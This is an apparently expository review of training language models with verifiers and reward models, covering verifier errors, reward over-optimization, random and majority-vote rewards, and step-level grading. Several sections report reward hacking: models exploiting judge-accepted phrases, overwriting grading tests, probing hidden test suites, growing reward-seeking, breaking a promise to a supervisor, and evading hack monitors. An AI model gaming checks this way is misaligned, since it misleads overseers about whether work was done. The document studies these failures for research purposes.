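Training can still work when 71% of accepted answers are wrong, depending on what the 49 wrong ones have in common. In the theory of Barzilai and colleagues, the average push on a choice is its share of accepted attempts minus its share of all attempts. If the checker's errors are random, right answers make up 2% of all attempts but 29% of accepted ones, a push of +0.27. Wrong answers fall from 98% to 71%, a push of −0.27, so the model still learns to answer correctly.

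Now suppose the 49 wrong answers all use one trick that always passes. The trick makes up 4.9% of all attempts and 71% of accepted ones, so its push is +0.66, compared with +0.27 for right answers. Both earn the full reward, but the trick starts out more common and its lead grows. The model therefore learns to use the trick, even though the error rate is the same as before.

### What each kind of check can get wrong

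| Verifier | What a pass establishes | How a wrong attempt can pass | How a right attempt can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer matching | The final answer equals the reference answer | Lucky guess, errors that cancel out, wrong reference | Unexpected format, such as 0.5 for 1/2 |
| Unit tests | The program gives the expected results on the tested inputs | A bug that no test triggers | A test that demands something the task did not ask for |
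| Proof checker | The proof establishes the formal statement | The formal statement is easier than the intended problem | The formal statement is a mistranslation that nobody could prove |

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of these errors. Answer matching mostly fails by rejecting right answers. In mathematics, at least 99% of the answers that such checkers accept are right, but on average they accept only 86% to 93% of the right answers. On general science questions, where correct answers vary more in wording, that average falls to between 35% and 58%. The acceptance rate also depends heavily on the software's settings. Four configurations of common checkers accepted between 54% and 95% of answers that were mathematically identical to the reference. One configuration also accepted any answer that was off by one when the reference was 10,000 or more.

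Unit tests more often make the opposite error of accepting incorrect programs, because a program can be wrong on inputs that nobody tested. When researchers expanded the tests 80-fold for HumanEval, a set of programming problems, pass rates fell by up to 19% to 29%. For 28.5% of sampled tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to repair real software, an attacker that refined its attempts found a known-incorrect repair that passed the tests. Adding tests can also create tests that reject correct programs. When language models wrote tests to close such gaps, 62% of the tests were defective and rejected the correct repair.

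With a proof checker such as Lean, the risk lies in translating the problem into a formal statement. A statement about "every whole number that is both even and odd" is true whatever it claims, because no such numbers exist. An audit of five sets of formal problems, cited by Gupta and Joshi, reported 4,833 faults, including empty statements like this one, unprovable statements, and loopholes in the surrounding software. Errors can also arise when a language model translates each answer into a formal statement before proving it. In one such system, 84.5% of the accepted answers were correct.

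### How much error training tolerates

The random case in the example above has a general form. If the verifier's errors don't depend on anything in the attempt except whether it is right, the average reward gap between a right and a wrong attempt is

J = (share of right answers accepted) − (share of wrong answers accepted).

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so only this gap guides learning. The checker in the example has J = 1 − 0.05 = 0.95, so its signal is nearly full strength even though most of the attempts it rewards are wrong. According to *Rate or Fate?* (2026), a model trained with a noisy verifier learns more slowly when J is positive, learns nothing useful when J is zero and gets worse when J is negative. More computation can compensate for a small positive J but not for a negative one.

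Experimental results are mostly consistent with this. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment in which researchers flipped every reward on 40% of the questions, which gives J = 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% under correct rewards. When the researchers flipped the rewards on half the questions, making J zero, the model learned nothing.

This tolerance varies, however. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% of questions were flipped, although J was still 0.4. In another study, flipping the rewards of whole groups of attempts did little harm up to 15%, but flipping 10% of individual attempts lowered the score by 3.0 to 4.7 points. False positives also seem to do more harm than false negatives at the same J. In a programming experiment with J = 0.3, the model scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared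 with 20.8 with a correct verifier. The evidence is also narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

Verifier errors that a model can trigger are much more harmful. In controlled arithmetic tasks, researchers changed the verifier so that it also accepted any response with a certain feature. When the feature was the word "python", pass@1 ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct verifier. When it was the opening "Certainly", training stalled at 64.3%. A trigger that worked only half the time was not rewarding enough for the model to adopt. The damage depended on how common the trigger was at the start of training and how much reward it added.

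A similar pattern appeared in the ordinary training of Reflection's model Beam. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the developers used a behaviour's frequency before RL and its advantage under the reward to predict how common it would become. This was more accurate than using frequency alone. The developers used these predictions to suppress habits like unnecessary formatting.

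False positives from real tests don't always give the model a trick to learn. Gupta and Joshi describe training on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks whose original tests accepted some wrong programs. The weak tests inflated the training score by about 8.4 points, but accuracy on separate problems barely changed, and the false positives did not increase over 800 steps. The wrong programs probably shared little that the model could reuse across tasks. Even so, *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) criticises recent projects for rewarding models on the share of MBPP tests passed without examining whether the tests are adequate.

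### Why learned scores get worse under training

Errors that RL can exploit are much harder to avoid with a learned reward model. The reward model has learned from a limited set of human comparisons, so it scores some answers too high and others too low. RL favours answers with high scores, whether they are good or just overrated, so the more strongly it optimizes the score, the more of the gain comes from overrating. RL also moves the model's writing away from the kind of text in the original comparisons, where the reward model was most accurate. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimization as the stage at which a higher learned score means lower true quality.

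The standard demonstration is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Leo Gao and colleagues. Collecting human judgements throughout training would have been expensive, so they used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained other reward models on its judgements, optimised language models against these proxies, and tracked both scores. The gold score rose at first and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. If d is the square root of the divergence between the trained model and the original, the gold score under RL closely followed

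d × (α − β log d),

where α and β depend on the proxy. The score peaks when log d = α/β − 1, and further training makes the answers worse. A better proxy delays the decline. Penalising the model for moving away from its starting point, a common safeguard, brought no measurable improvement in the gold score at a given divergence.

The same weakness appears in current language models that judge whether an answer matches the reference. In 2025 researchers found that some of these judges would accept a response consisting only of a colon or a stock opening phrase. Gupta and Joshi recount that when one group trained a model against such a judge, 94% of the model's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:". In another experiment, on competition mathematics, 5 of 10 training runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers. Fine-tuning the judge to reject the phrases researchers had already found prevented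 these collapses, but a new search found other phrases that the judge accepted between 9% and 31% of the time. Scores for individual steps and judges that grade open-ended answers can fail in the same way.

### Random rewards that raised scores

Some results seem to show that a correct reward is unnecessary. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Rewarding wrong answers also raised its scores. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested random rewards and rewards for wrong answers, including an inverted reward that gives 1 to wrong answers and 0 to right ones.

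A random reward can't carry information about mathematics, so the gains must come from something the model already had. Models from other families, Llama and OLMo2, improved little or got worse when trained the same way. The gains also largely disappeared on the 2025 AIME. Shao and colleagues proposed that training amplified Qwen's existing tendency to reason in the style of computer code, which helps it with mathematics.

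Clipping, which limits how much a token's probability can change, could have this effect. Under random rewards, increases and decreases in probability should cancel out on average. But with the usual limit of 20%, training has no incentive to raise a token's probability from 10% to above 12% in one round, while a token at 90% can rise to 100% because its limit is 108%. The increases and decreases then no longer cancel, and training may favour what the model was already likely to write.

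*Reasoning or Memorization?* gives another explanation, that Qwen had seen the test problems before. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a new benchmark without this contamination, only correct rewards brought stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the effect to particular layers that seem to retrieve memorised answers. However, it counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before RLVR and right afterwards, which could also happen for other reasons.

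Contamination may not fully explain why random rewards raise scores. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) found gains from random rewards in models outside the Qwen family too, using training data that its authors believe Qwen had not seen. They calculate that the bias from clipping is too small to teach the model anything and argue that the effect depends on how strong the model already is. The cause is still in dispute, but none of these explanations implies that random rewards teach the model new mathematics. The results are best read as a warning that a higher score on an old benchmark doesn't show that the reward was informative.

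### Majority votes and the model's own confidence

A developer without reference answers can treat the model's most common answer as correct and reward the attempts that agree with it. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, the most common answer was right on only 37% of problems at the start, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. Even when the most common answer is wrong, most wrong attempts give a different answer and correctly receive no reward. This training raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the 2024 AIME from 12.9% to 40.2%, although contamination may have inflated that result.

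The remaining errors all favor the same wrong answer. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts give the answer 75, 2 give the correct answer of 77, and the other 10 all differ. The reward is correct for those 10, but training makes 75 more likely and 77 less likely. 75 will then get more votes next time, and nothing in the training can correct this error.

In one comparison, every reward of this kind eventually led to collapse in longer runs on large problem sets, with the most stable lasting about 1,000 steps. In one majority-vote run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps while the training score kept rising. Rewarding a model's confidence has the same flaw, since a model can become more confident without becoming more accurate. The damage may not show in average scores for a while. Across three models, training on such rewards made 21.6% of problems unsolvable and only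 0.7% newly solvable, although pass@1 stayed the same or rose.

A little outside checking helps a lot. When researchers used Lean to confirm the majority answer before rewarding it, three models did about as well as they did when trained with reference answers. In another study, supplying correct answers for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose those problems carefully, but not when they chose them at random. Agreement can therefore replace many reference answers, as long as an independent check catches the shared mistakes.

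### When the model attacks the check

Coding and agent tasks give a model more ways to exploit a verifier, because it can run programs, read files and sometimes change the software that grades it. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) notes that the documents published with recent leading models report such reward hacking.

Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, gave it tasks with hidden test suites. The model put code into its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests, according to *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026). Such code can raise the score without improving the solution. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same software.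 Because METR found this in an evaluation and not in training, the case shows that the model had the habit but not which rewards produced it.

Models don't always learn to hack a reward, even when they can tamper with the check. In experiments that Gupta and Joshi describe, models could overwrite the tests that graded them, but only two of eight learned to do so through RL alone. The researchers then fine-tuned six models on traces from another model, 1.2% of which contained hacks. Two of the six started hacking within 100 RL steps, and their real performance collapsed. Apparently, a few examples of hacking can give RL a starting point that would otherwise have to arise by chance.

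Developers can use another program to monitor attempts and penalise the hacks it detects. Hu and colleagues point out that this can teach the model to hack in ways the monitor misses. Their alternative, GRAFT, directs what the model learns from detected hacks into a separate set of parameters, which the developer deletes after training. In their experiments, this also removed some hacks the monitor had not detected, but they tested only small models and simple monitors.

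### Learning to aim at the grader

A correct verifier gives correct work the same reward whether the model was trying to do the task or to score well with the grader. Højmark and colleagues call the second tendency reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards, so it differs from that of a model trying to do the task only when the grader rewards something other than what the model's users or developers want.

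To create such a conflict, the researchers fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. One copy's documents stated that the grader prefers a certain coding style and users prefer the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. None of the documents described how AI models behave, so the copies had no example to imitate. If each copy then writes code in the style its documents attributed to the grader, the model is following the grader's preference over the users'. The method mostly identified the right authority in test models that the researchers had trained to please the grader, users or company leaders.

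They applied it to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in an RL run without safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones did. The versions differed little when the conflict was between two other authorities, such as users and the law, so the later ones had not simply become more responsive to the documents.

The researchers also tested whether the models would keep a promise. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but its task then turned out to be impossible without that tool. The table shows how often the models broke the promise.

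| Version of o3 | Documents state that the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents state that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended far more on what it believed the grader wanted. It broke the promise about as often before reading the documents, so the documents about honest grading caused most of the change. In a separate test, extra training on reward hacking raised the average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

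These results show that reward-seeking can grow during RL, but not that it always does. The increase in o3 was clear on two of the four main coding tests, and results on the other two were mixed. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) attempted a replication and found no such effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RLVR. The o3 result comes from a single training run, so differences between the models or their training could explain the disagreement.

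One possible explanation for the growth is the variety of training tasks. In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research introduce a mathematical framework, Trait Selection Decomposition. The framework measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and the researchers tested it on several models and training methods. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as trying to satisfy the grader.

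An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, shows how this could happen. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 training updates. In a single environment, a trick that works only there and a general habit of working out what the grader rewards can each get 1,000 updates of practice. If the updates are spread over 100 environments, each local trick gets only 10. The general habit also gets 10 in each environment, but some practice from the other 99 carries over. If a tenth of it does, that adds 99 × 10 × 0.1 = 99, for a total of 109. With enough environments, a general habit that starts out rare can therefore overtake the local tricks.

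The toy model assumes that thinking about the grader helps on average and that this skill carries over at least as well as ordinary skills do. It also treats every attempt as either reward-seeking or not, which its author calls unrealistic. One reader objected that arithmetic also carries over to many environments but isn't reward-seeking. Varied training should favour useful general skills because they carry over too, so the outcome depends on how much a model gains from thinking about the grader compared with getting better at the task.

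## Should the steps be graded as well as the answer?

Even a verifier that never misjudges an answer will accept some solutions with bad reasoning. The steps may be wrong, or they may have no effect on the answer.

In *Milestones over Outcome*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on geometry problems and found that they often reached the right answer despite wrong steps. Each problem in their benchmark, GeoGoal, requires a series of intermediate values before the final one, and a program can check every value. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro got the final value right on 82.8% of the problems but got all the values right on only 44.5%. So on 38.3% of the problems, it reached the right answer despite at least one wrong value. For OpenAI's o4-mini, the share was 46.9%. Some of these errors may have been harmless, since a model can reach the answer by another route.

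### Steps that have no effect

*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini et al., 2026) introduced two measures of how much a reasoning trace contributes to an answer.

Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR) measures how far the model's answer depends on its trace. The researchers cut the trace after its first k tokens, make the model answer immediately, and record the probability pₖ of its original answer. With the full trace of T tokens, this probability is p_T. Then

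CIR = the average over k of JS(pₖ, p_T),

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. Suppose the answer has a probability of 10% throughout the first half of the trace and 90% from then on. With natural logarithms, each term in the first half is about 0.37, so the CIR is about 0.18. If the probability is already 90% before the model writes anything and stays there, the CIR is zero.

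Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR) measures whether a reader could get the answer from the trace alone. The researchers delete the answer wherever it appears in the trace, then ask another model, GPT-4o-mini, to work it out twice, once with the original question and once without. SR is 1 if the two attempts agree and 0 if they don't. The test is lenient because a trace can pass with steps missing. Neither measure tests whether the steps are correct.

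Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with RLVR on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of automatically scored puzzles. CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR on 17. On 18 tasks, CIR ended below 0.1, so the model's answer was largely fixed before it began to reason. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points.

The likely reason is that the model could do many of these tasks without written steps. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, a version trained to answer directly scored about 5 points higher on average than the reasoning version. On the other tasks, it scored 18 points lower. An outcome reward makes a trace useful only if it helps the model get the answer.

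*Correlation or Causation* (2025) found that RLVR did improve the causal structure of models' reasoning, while distillation through SFT did not. Wen and colleagues also found that RLVR made sound reasoning more common in mathematics. The choice of tasks may explain part of the difference, since reasoning models depend heavily on their reasoning traces in competition mathematics.

Yu and colleagues tested two remedies. One was a little SFT before RL, on up to 512 traces that OpenAI's o3-mini had written as if teaching a student. The model learned to reproduce the reasoning in these traces but not the answers. On eight tasks where CIR and SR had both been close to zero, SFT on 64 examples raised CIR to about 0.4 by the end of RL, compared with 0.05 without SFT, and SR to about 0.65, compared with less than 0.1. Accuracy levelled off at around 30% without SFT and reached 50% to 63% with larger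 sets of examples.

The other remedy needs no examples and adds the trace's CIR or SR to the outcome reward, with equal weight. Each bonus generally raised both measures, while accuracy stayed about the same as with ordinary RLVR. A model could inflate its SR by copying the question into its trace, so the researchers also used a stricter version that deletes paraphrases of the question, and scores rose on that version too. The bonuses make a trace more informative, but they don't teach the task, and they didn't reliably raise accuracy where it had started near zero.

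### Grading each step

To reward correct steps, a developer needs someone or something to grade them. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared feedback on steps with feedback on final answers alone, using GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems. Feedback on final answers alone led to about as many correct answers and took less labelling. To get sound steps as well, the researchers needed feedback on the steps or a model trained to imitate it. Their best results reduced wrong final answers from the previous best of 16.8% to 12.7%, and faulty reasoning among solutions with the right answer from 14.0% to 3.4%.

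*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) applied the idea to harder problems from MATH. People labelled about 800,000 steps in solutions written by a model, and the researchers trained a process reward model to predict the labels. They then used it to pick the best of many solutions to each of 500 test problems. Its choice was right 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for a reward model trained on final answers. That is a relative improvement of about 8%, as *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) also reports.

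In a smaller experiment, Lightman and colleagues trained reward models on identical solutions and changed only the labels, using their large process reward model in place of human graders. Step labels worked best at every dataset size, from 1 to 200 solutions per problem. Labels for whole solutions worked noticeably better when they came from the large model than from checking the final answer. A final-answer check accepts solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, so part of the advantage of step labels probably comes from avoiding those false positives.

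These reward models only chose between finished solutions. Training a model on the grades is harder, because the model can learn to exploit the grader's mistakes.

Human labels are also expensive. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes a cheaper method, used in Math-Shepherd, in which a model finishes the solution several times from each step. The step's score is the share of these continuations that reach the right answer, so if six of eight do, the score is 0.75. A more elaborate version searches a tree of possible continuations. The score estimates the chance of success from that point, so a wrong step can still score high if the model usually corrects the mistake.

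DeepSeek tried process rewards for R1 but dropped them, for three reasons given in the preprint of its paper. It is hard to define a single step in general reasoning. It is also hard to tell whether a step is right, since automatic labels were not good enough and human labelling doesn't scale. Finally, a learned grader leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes extra resources and complicates training. DeepSeek did find such graders useful for ranking finished answers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, still describes process rewards as harder to collect than outcome rewards and easier to hack if badly specified.

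Lee and colleagues found that most wrong steps in long traces do no harm. A grader that penalised every wrong step would discourage the model from trying ideas that might fail.

### Does an outcome contain less information?

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, under certain conditions, grading every step teaches only modestly more than giving a single grade at the end. In their setting, every step has a true score, and an attempt's total is the sum of its steps' scores. Process supervision reveals each step's score, while outcome supervision reveals only the total.

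A learner can often recover the missing scores for individual steps by comparing attempts. Suppose each attempt consists of a choice between A and B, then a choice between C and D, and only the whole attempt is graded. The scores are 0.9 for A and C, 0.5 for A and D, 0.6 for B and C, and 0.2 for B and D. A is therefore worth 0.3 more than B, and C is worth 0.4 more than D.

Jia and colleagues do this for attempts with H steps by fitting step scores to the totals of N recorded attempts. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error in the estimated value of any policy is at most a constant times

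H^(3/2) × √(C × log(M/δ) / N).

M is the number of candidate scoring rules, which must include the true one. C measures how well the recorded attempts cover the choices of the policy in question. It is the largest ratio of how often that policy makes a choice in a given situation to how often the choice appears in the data. For a fixed error, the number of attempts needed grows with the cube of H, so doubling the number of steps requires eight times as many attempts. This growth is polynomial, whereas many researchers had expected it to be exponential.

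They expected this because whole attempts are hard to cover. If the recorded attempts choose at random between two options at each of 20 steps, any particular sequence appears about once in a million attempts, but each option at a given step appears in half of them. If the situation at a step doesn't depend on earlier choices, C is only 2.

But for a language model, the situation is normally the entire text so far. Two attempts that differ in an early word never reach the same situation again, so C can be as large as the ratio for whole attempts, about a million in this example. Jia and colleagues point this out when they discuss token-level training. Their guarantee is much more useful for tasks like robotics, where different histories can lead to the same position.

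The theorem also covers only data collected in advance, whereas RL collects new attempts as the model changes. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis to this case. It gives an algorithm that needs a polynomial number of attempts when a related measure of coverage is small. But it also constructs a two-step problem in which the number of attempts needed with outcome feedback grows exponentially with d, the number of dimensions in the reward function. With feedback on each step, the number grows only as d².

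The theorem also does not address how much computation learning takes. In the 32-bit parity task that Wies and colleagues studied, a learner that could test every candidate set of bits would almost always be able to identify the right one from 40 random examples. Yet their transformer did not learn the task from final answers alone.

"Process supervision" also means something different in the theorem than it does when people grade steps. In this theory, if only the final answer earns a reward, the true score of every earlier step is zero, and the learner would gain no information from seeing those zeros. A person who marks a step as wrong adds a new judgement about the mathematics, so the theorem doesn't show that human step labels are redundant.

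Jia and colleagues also analyse step rewards estimated from continuations, as in Math-Shepherd. They prove that the best policy stays the same if each step's reward is the change in the chance of success, but may differ if the reward is the chance itself.

For example, suppose the chance of success starts at 50%. In one attempt, it moves to 20%, 40% and then 100%. In another, it moves to 80%, 90% and then 0%. Adding up the chances after each step gives 1.6 for the success and 1.7 for the failure, because the failed attempt looked promising for longer. Adding up the changes from step to step gives +0.5 for the success and −0.5 for the failure. Prakash and Buvanesh found that even a reward based on these changes doesn't help on a problem the model never solves.

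### Matching an expert's steps

If a model never solves a problem, a developer can reward it for writing what an expert would write next. Deng, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, split DeepSeek-R1's solutions to about 1,000 hard problems into steps. The model in training sees the problem and the expert's steps so far, thinks in its own words, and writes the next step. The reward is

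2 × (matching elements) / (total elements in both versions),

or −1 if the model breaks the required format. The thinking itself isn't graded, so the model can reason in its own way.

This reward measures similarity to the expert's text, not correctness. If the expert writes "x = 4" and the model writes "x = 5", four of the five characters match and the reward is 0.8. If the model writes "4 = x", which is correct, only three characters match in order and the reward is 0.6.

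Despite this, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved on four sets of competition-level problems:

| Training | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 24.6 |
| SFT on the expert's reasoning | 16.6 |
| RL with a reward for the final answer | 24.5 |
| The same, starting partway through expert solutions (R³) | 26.6 |
| RL with a reward for similarity to the whole solution | 25.9 |
| RL with a reward for similarity at each step (SRL) | 27.6 |
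| SRL, then a reward for the final answer | 28.3 |

The advantage of grading the steps is less certain than it looks in the table. The individual scores reported for SRL average 26.9%, not 27.6%, so SRL barely beats R³. R³ also uses expert solutions but rewards only the final answer, so much of the benefit may come from starting partway through a good solution. SRL also depended on filtering out steps for which all rollouts earned similar rewards, and without the filter it averaged 24.7%.

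The results in programming were stronger. Deng and colleagues used 5,000 successful repairs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, treating each command as a step. When told which files to edit, the trained 7-billion-parameter model fixed 14.8% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. A model trained by SFT from the same starting point fixed 8.4%. The method may suit commands because they can be written in fewer reasonable ways than a line of mathematics, although Deng and colleagues didn't test this.

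### Checking intermediate values

Chen, Fu and colleagues developed a reward for geometry, Sub-Goal Verifiable Reward (SGVR), that checks numerical answers and so doesn't need to compare wording. A program first generates proofs and formally verifies them. SGVR then turns each statement in a proof into a question with a numerical answer. If the proof establishes that AB and CD have equal length, the question is what |AB|/|CD| equals, and the answer is 1. The model has to answer the whole series, ending with the original question, and its reward is the share it gets right. A model that gets eight out of ten right earns 0.8, even if its final answer is wrong.

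The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, which can read diagrams, on 256 such problems. Its average geometry score rose from 36.7% to 46.4%. With a reward for the final answer alone, it reached 39.2%, so checking the intermediate values accounts for 7.2 of the 9.7 points gained.

However, these averages include three measures of intermediate values on GeoGoal, which SGVR directly rewards. The other six scores are for final answers on geometry tests other than GeoGoal, and they average 45.5% for the untrained model, 43.4% with the final-answer reward and 49.6% with SGVR. SGVR's gain over the untrained model is therefore smaller on these tests, at about four points. SGVR also raised scores on two sets of general mathematics problems from 42.9% to 50.9%, compared with 46.3% for the final-answer reward.

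Partial credit was important. On GeoGoal, SGVR raised the share of individual values the model got right from 50.2% to 87.7%, and the share of problems with every value right from 2.3% to 15.2%. When the researchers rewarded the model only when every value was right, the share of fully correct problems reached 9.4%, probably because complete successes were too rare to learn from. Average accuracy also fell as the researchers hid more of the intermediate questions during training.

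SGVR checks the values but not the reasoning that connects them, so a model may still guess that two lengths are equal. It also specifies which intermediate values to find, so it trains the model to work through steps it is given rather than to break the problem into steps itself.

### Learned graders and reward hacking

Most problems have no verified proofs, so the only practical grader is often a learned process reward model. In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) tested what happens when a model trains on such a grader's scores. They rewarded each solution with the product of all its step scores, without checking the answer.

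On hard problems from MATH, the product rose quickly while the share of verified answers stayed almost flat. This alone is weak evidence of reward hacking, because the researchers had chosen problems on which the model always failed, and no method made much progress on them. Scores from a second process reward model, which was not used in training, are stronger evidence. The trained model's solutions scored 0.51 with the process reward model used in training but only 0.03 with the second. With VeriGate, the researchers' own method, the scores were 0.20 and 0.14. The two methods produced about the same share of correct answers, 1.7% and 1.6%.

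Wrong solutions with high scores tended to be longer and have more steps than those with low scores. They also overused certain stock words. In one example, the model worked through a geometry problem in neatly numbered steps but got the wrong answer.

Training on step scores alone also seriously hurt a small model when the full MATH training set was used. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct scored 14.2% on MATH-500, compared with 39.8% after ordinary GRPO. The 7-billion-parameter version was nearly unaffected, scoring 61.0% with step scores alone and 61.7% with ordinary GRPO. The grader was less reliable on harder problems, where it gave low scores to many correct solutions.

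VeriGate uses the step scores only when every attempt in a group fails. If some attempts succeed, it applies ordinary GRPO to the verified answers. When all fail, each step's reward is the sum of the scores from that step onwards, and VeriGate compares this sum with the average for all steps in the group.

Agrawal and colleagues prove that a model gains nothing from a trick that shifts or rescales all these sums equally. But it can still gain by adding steps. Suppose every step scores 0.5, and one solution has three steps and another has six. The sums start at 1.5 in the short solution and 3.0 in the long one, and the average of all nine sums is 1.5. Training then reinforces the opening of the long solution but not the opening of the short one, even though every step received the same score.

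Across six tests, VeriGate scored about 3 points higher than GRPO with the small model and 1.6 points higher with the larger one. Most of its protection against hacking seems to come from checking answers first. When the researchers added that rule to the method that multiplies step scores, the small model's score on MATH-500 recovered from 14.2% to 39.6%.

### When step grades are worth having

If a model sometimes solves a problem and a verifier can reliably check the answer, a learned step grader adds little and makes errors of its own, which accumulate in long solutions. A grader that wrongly rejects 2% of good steps will reject at least one step in about 64% of flawless 50-step solutions, since 1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) also cites evidence that process reward models often generalise poorly to problems harder than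 those in GSM8K and MATH.

Step grades are more useful when every attempt fails. They also matter when people need the reasoning itself, as in teaching or a written proof. Uesato and colleagues recommend grading the answer where a reliable and complete check of it exists, and grading the steps elsewhere. But if nobody can check the result, the steps are often hard to check too. Step grading is safest when a program can check the steps directly, as with numerical values in geometry or inferences in a formal proof. With a learned grader, the developer needs a separate check, because the model can learn to raise its step scores without reasoning better.

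## Where does feedback on outcomes run out?

Feedback on outcomes runs out on open-ended problems, which have no single answer that a person or program can check easily and reliably. A problem can be difficult without being open-ended. An integral, for example, can be hard to find but is easy to check. To integrate x·eˣ, a model can use integration by parts, which differentiates one factor, integrates the other, and leaves a new integral to solve. If the model differentiates eˣ, it is left with the integral of ½x²·eˣ, which is harder than the original. If it differentiates x instead, only the integral of eˣ remains, and the answer is x·eˣ − eˣ, plus any constant. Differentiating this answer takes one line and gives back x·eˣ, which confirms that it is correct.

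A research plan has no such test. To find out whether RL gives models new abilities, Yue and colleagues gave models hundreds of attempts at existing problems, while Yuan and colleagues taught them invented functions. Both plans were sensible, yet researchers still disagree about the answer.

### What defeats the check

Some problems have too many good answers for a program to grade each attempt against a single reference. A designer can present the same data in dozens of clear charts, and a program that accepted only charts resembling one example would reject most of them. A program could check that each bar has the right height, but not that a reader will quickly see the point.

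Quality can also have several dimensions. Suppose someone asks for advice about a quarrel with a colleague. One answer scores 9 out of 10 for accuracy and 5 for tact, and another scores 6 and 9. The first answer wins by 7.8 to 6.9 if accuracy counts for 70% of the grade, but the second wins by 8.1 to 6.2 if tact counts for 70%. Both sets of weights are reasonable, so which answer ranks higher depends on who is grading.

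Other results arrive too late to be useful for training. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, gives the example of choosing a new research direction. DeepSeek used 16 rollouts per question to train R1-Zero. If it takes two years to learn whether a research direction works, 16 rollouts would occupy 16 research teams for two years to give feedback on one question in one update.

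Some plans, such as a city's plan for a new railway, are carried out only once, and luck affects the result. If good plans succeeded 60% of the time and weaker ones 40%, it would take about 50 trials of each to tell them apart with reasonable confidence.

Finally, the value of an answer may lie in its argument or in the question it addresses. An essay on free will can defend either conclusion well or badly, so matching its conclusion to a reference answer wouldn't show how good the essay is. A mathematical proof is also an argument, and a proof checker can inspect every inference in it, but it can't determine whether the theorem was worth proving.

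### Choosing the parts without a score

Without a score for the outcome, a model also gets no feedback on how it divided the problem. Abdulsalam and colleagues showed that GRPO reinforces a step when it appears in a larger share of the correct rollouts than of the wrong ones. Suppose a model writes eight plans for finding out why fewer people in a town take the bus. Four divide the work by possible cause, such as fares, timetables and working from home, and the other four divide it into background reading, data collection and writing up. If no score separates the correct plans from the wrong ones, GRPO has no basis for reinforcing either way of dividing the work.

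If researchers carried out all eight plans, perhaps three of the four organised by cause would lead to the explanation, and only one of the four generic plans would. Dividing by cause would then appear in three of the four successes and one of the four failures, a difference of 0.75 − 0.25 = +0.5, so training would reinforce it. But nobody is going to carry out eight studies for one training example. If graders instead approve the plans that look most thorough, they might pass three generic plans and one organised by cause. The difference would then be −0.5, and training would teach the model to write generic plans.

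The separate parts may still be easy to check. A program can confirm that the model calculated the average fare correctly, but not that the study needed the average fare. A model could do every part correctly and still find out nothing about the buses. Methods that reward intermediate results, as Jiang and colleagues do with subproblems, avoid this problem because they take the parts from a solution already known to be right.

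Writing has the same weakness. According to *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), models optimised without a verifier tend to produce fluent but low-quality text.

### Does practice on checkable problems carry over?

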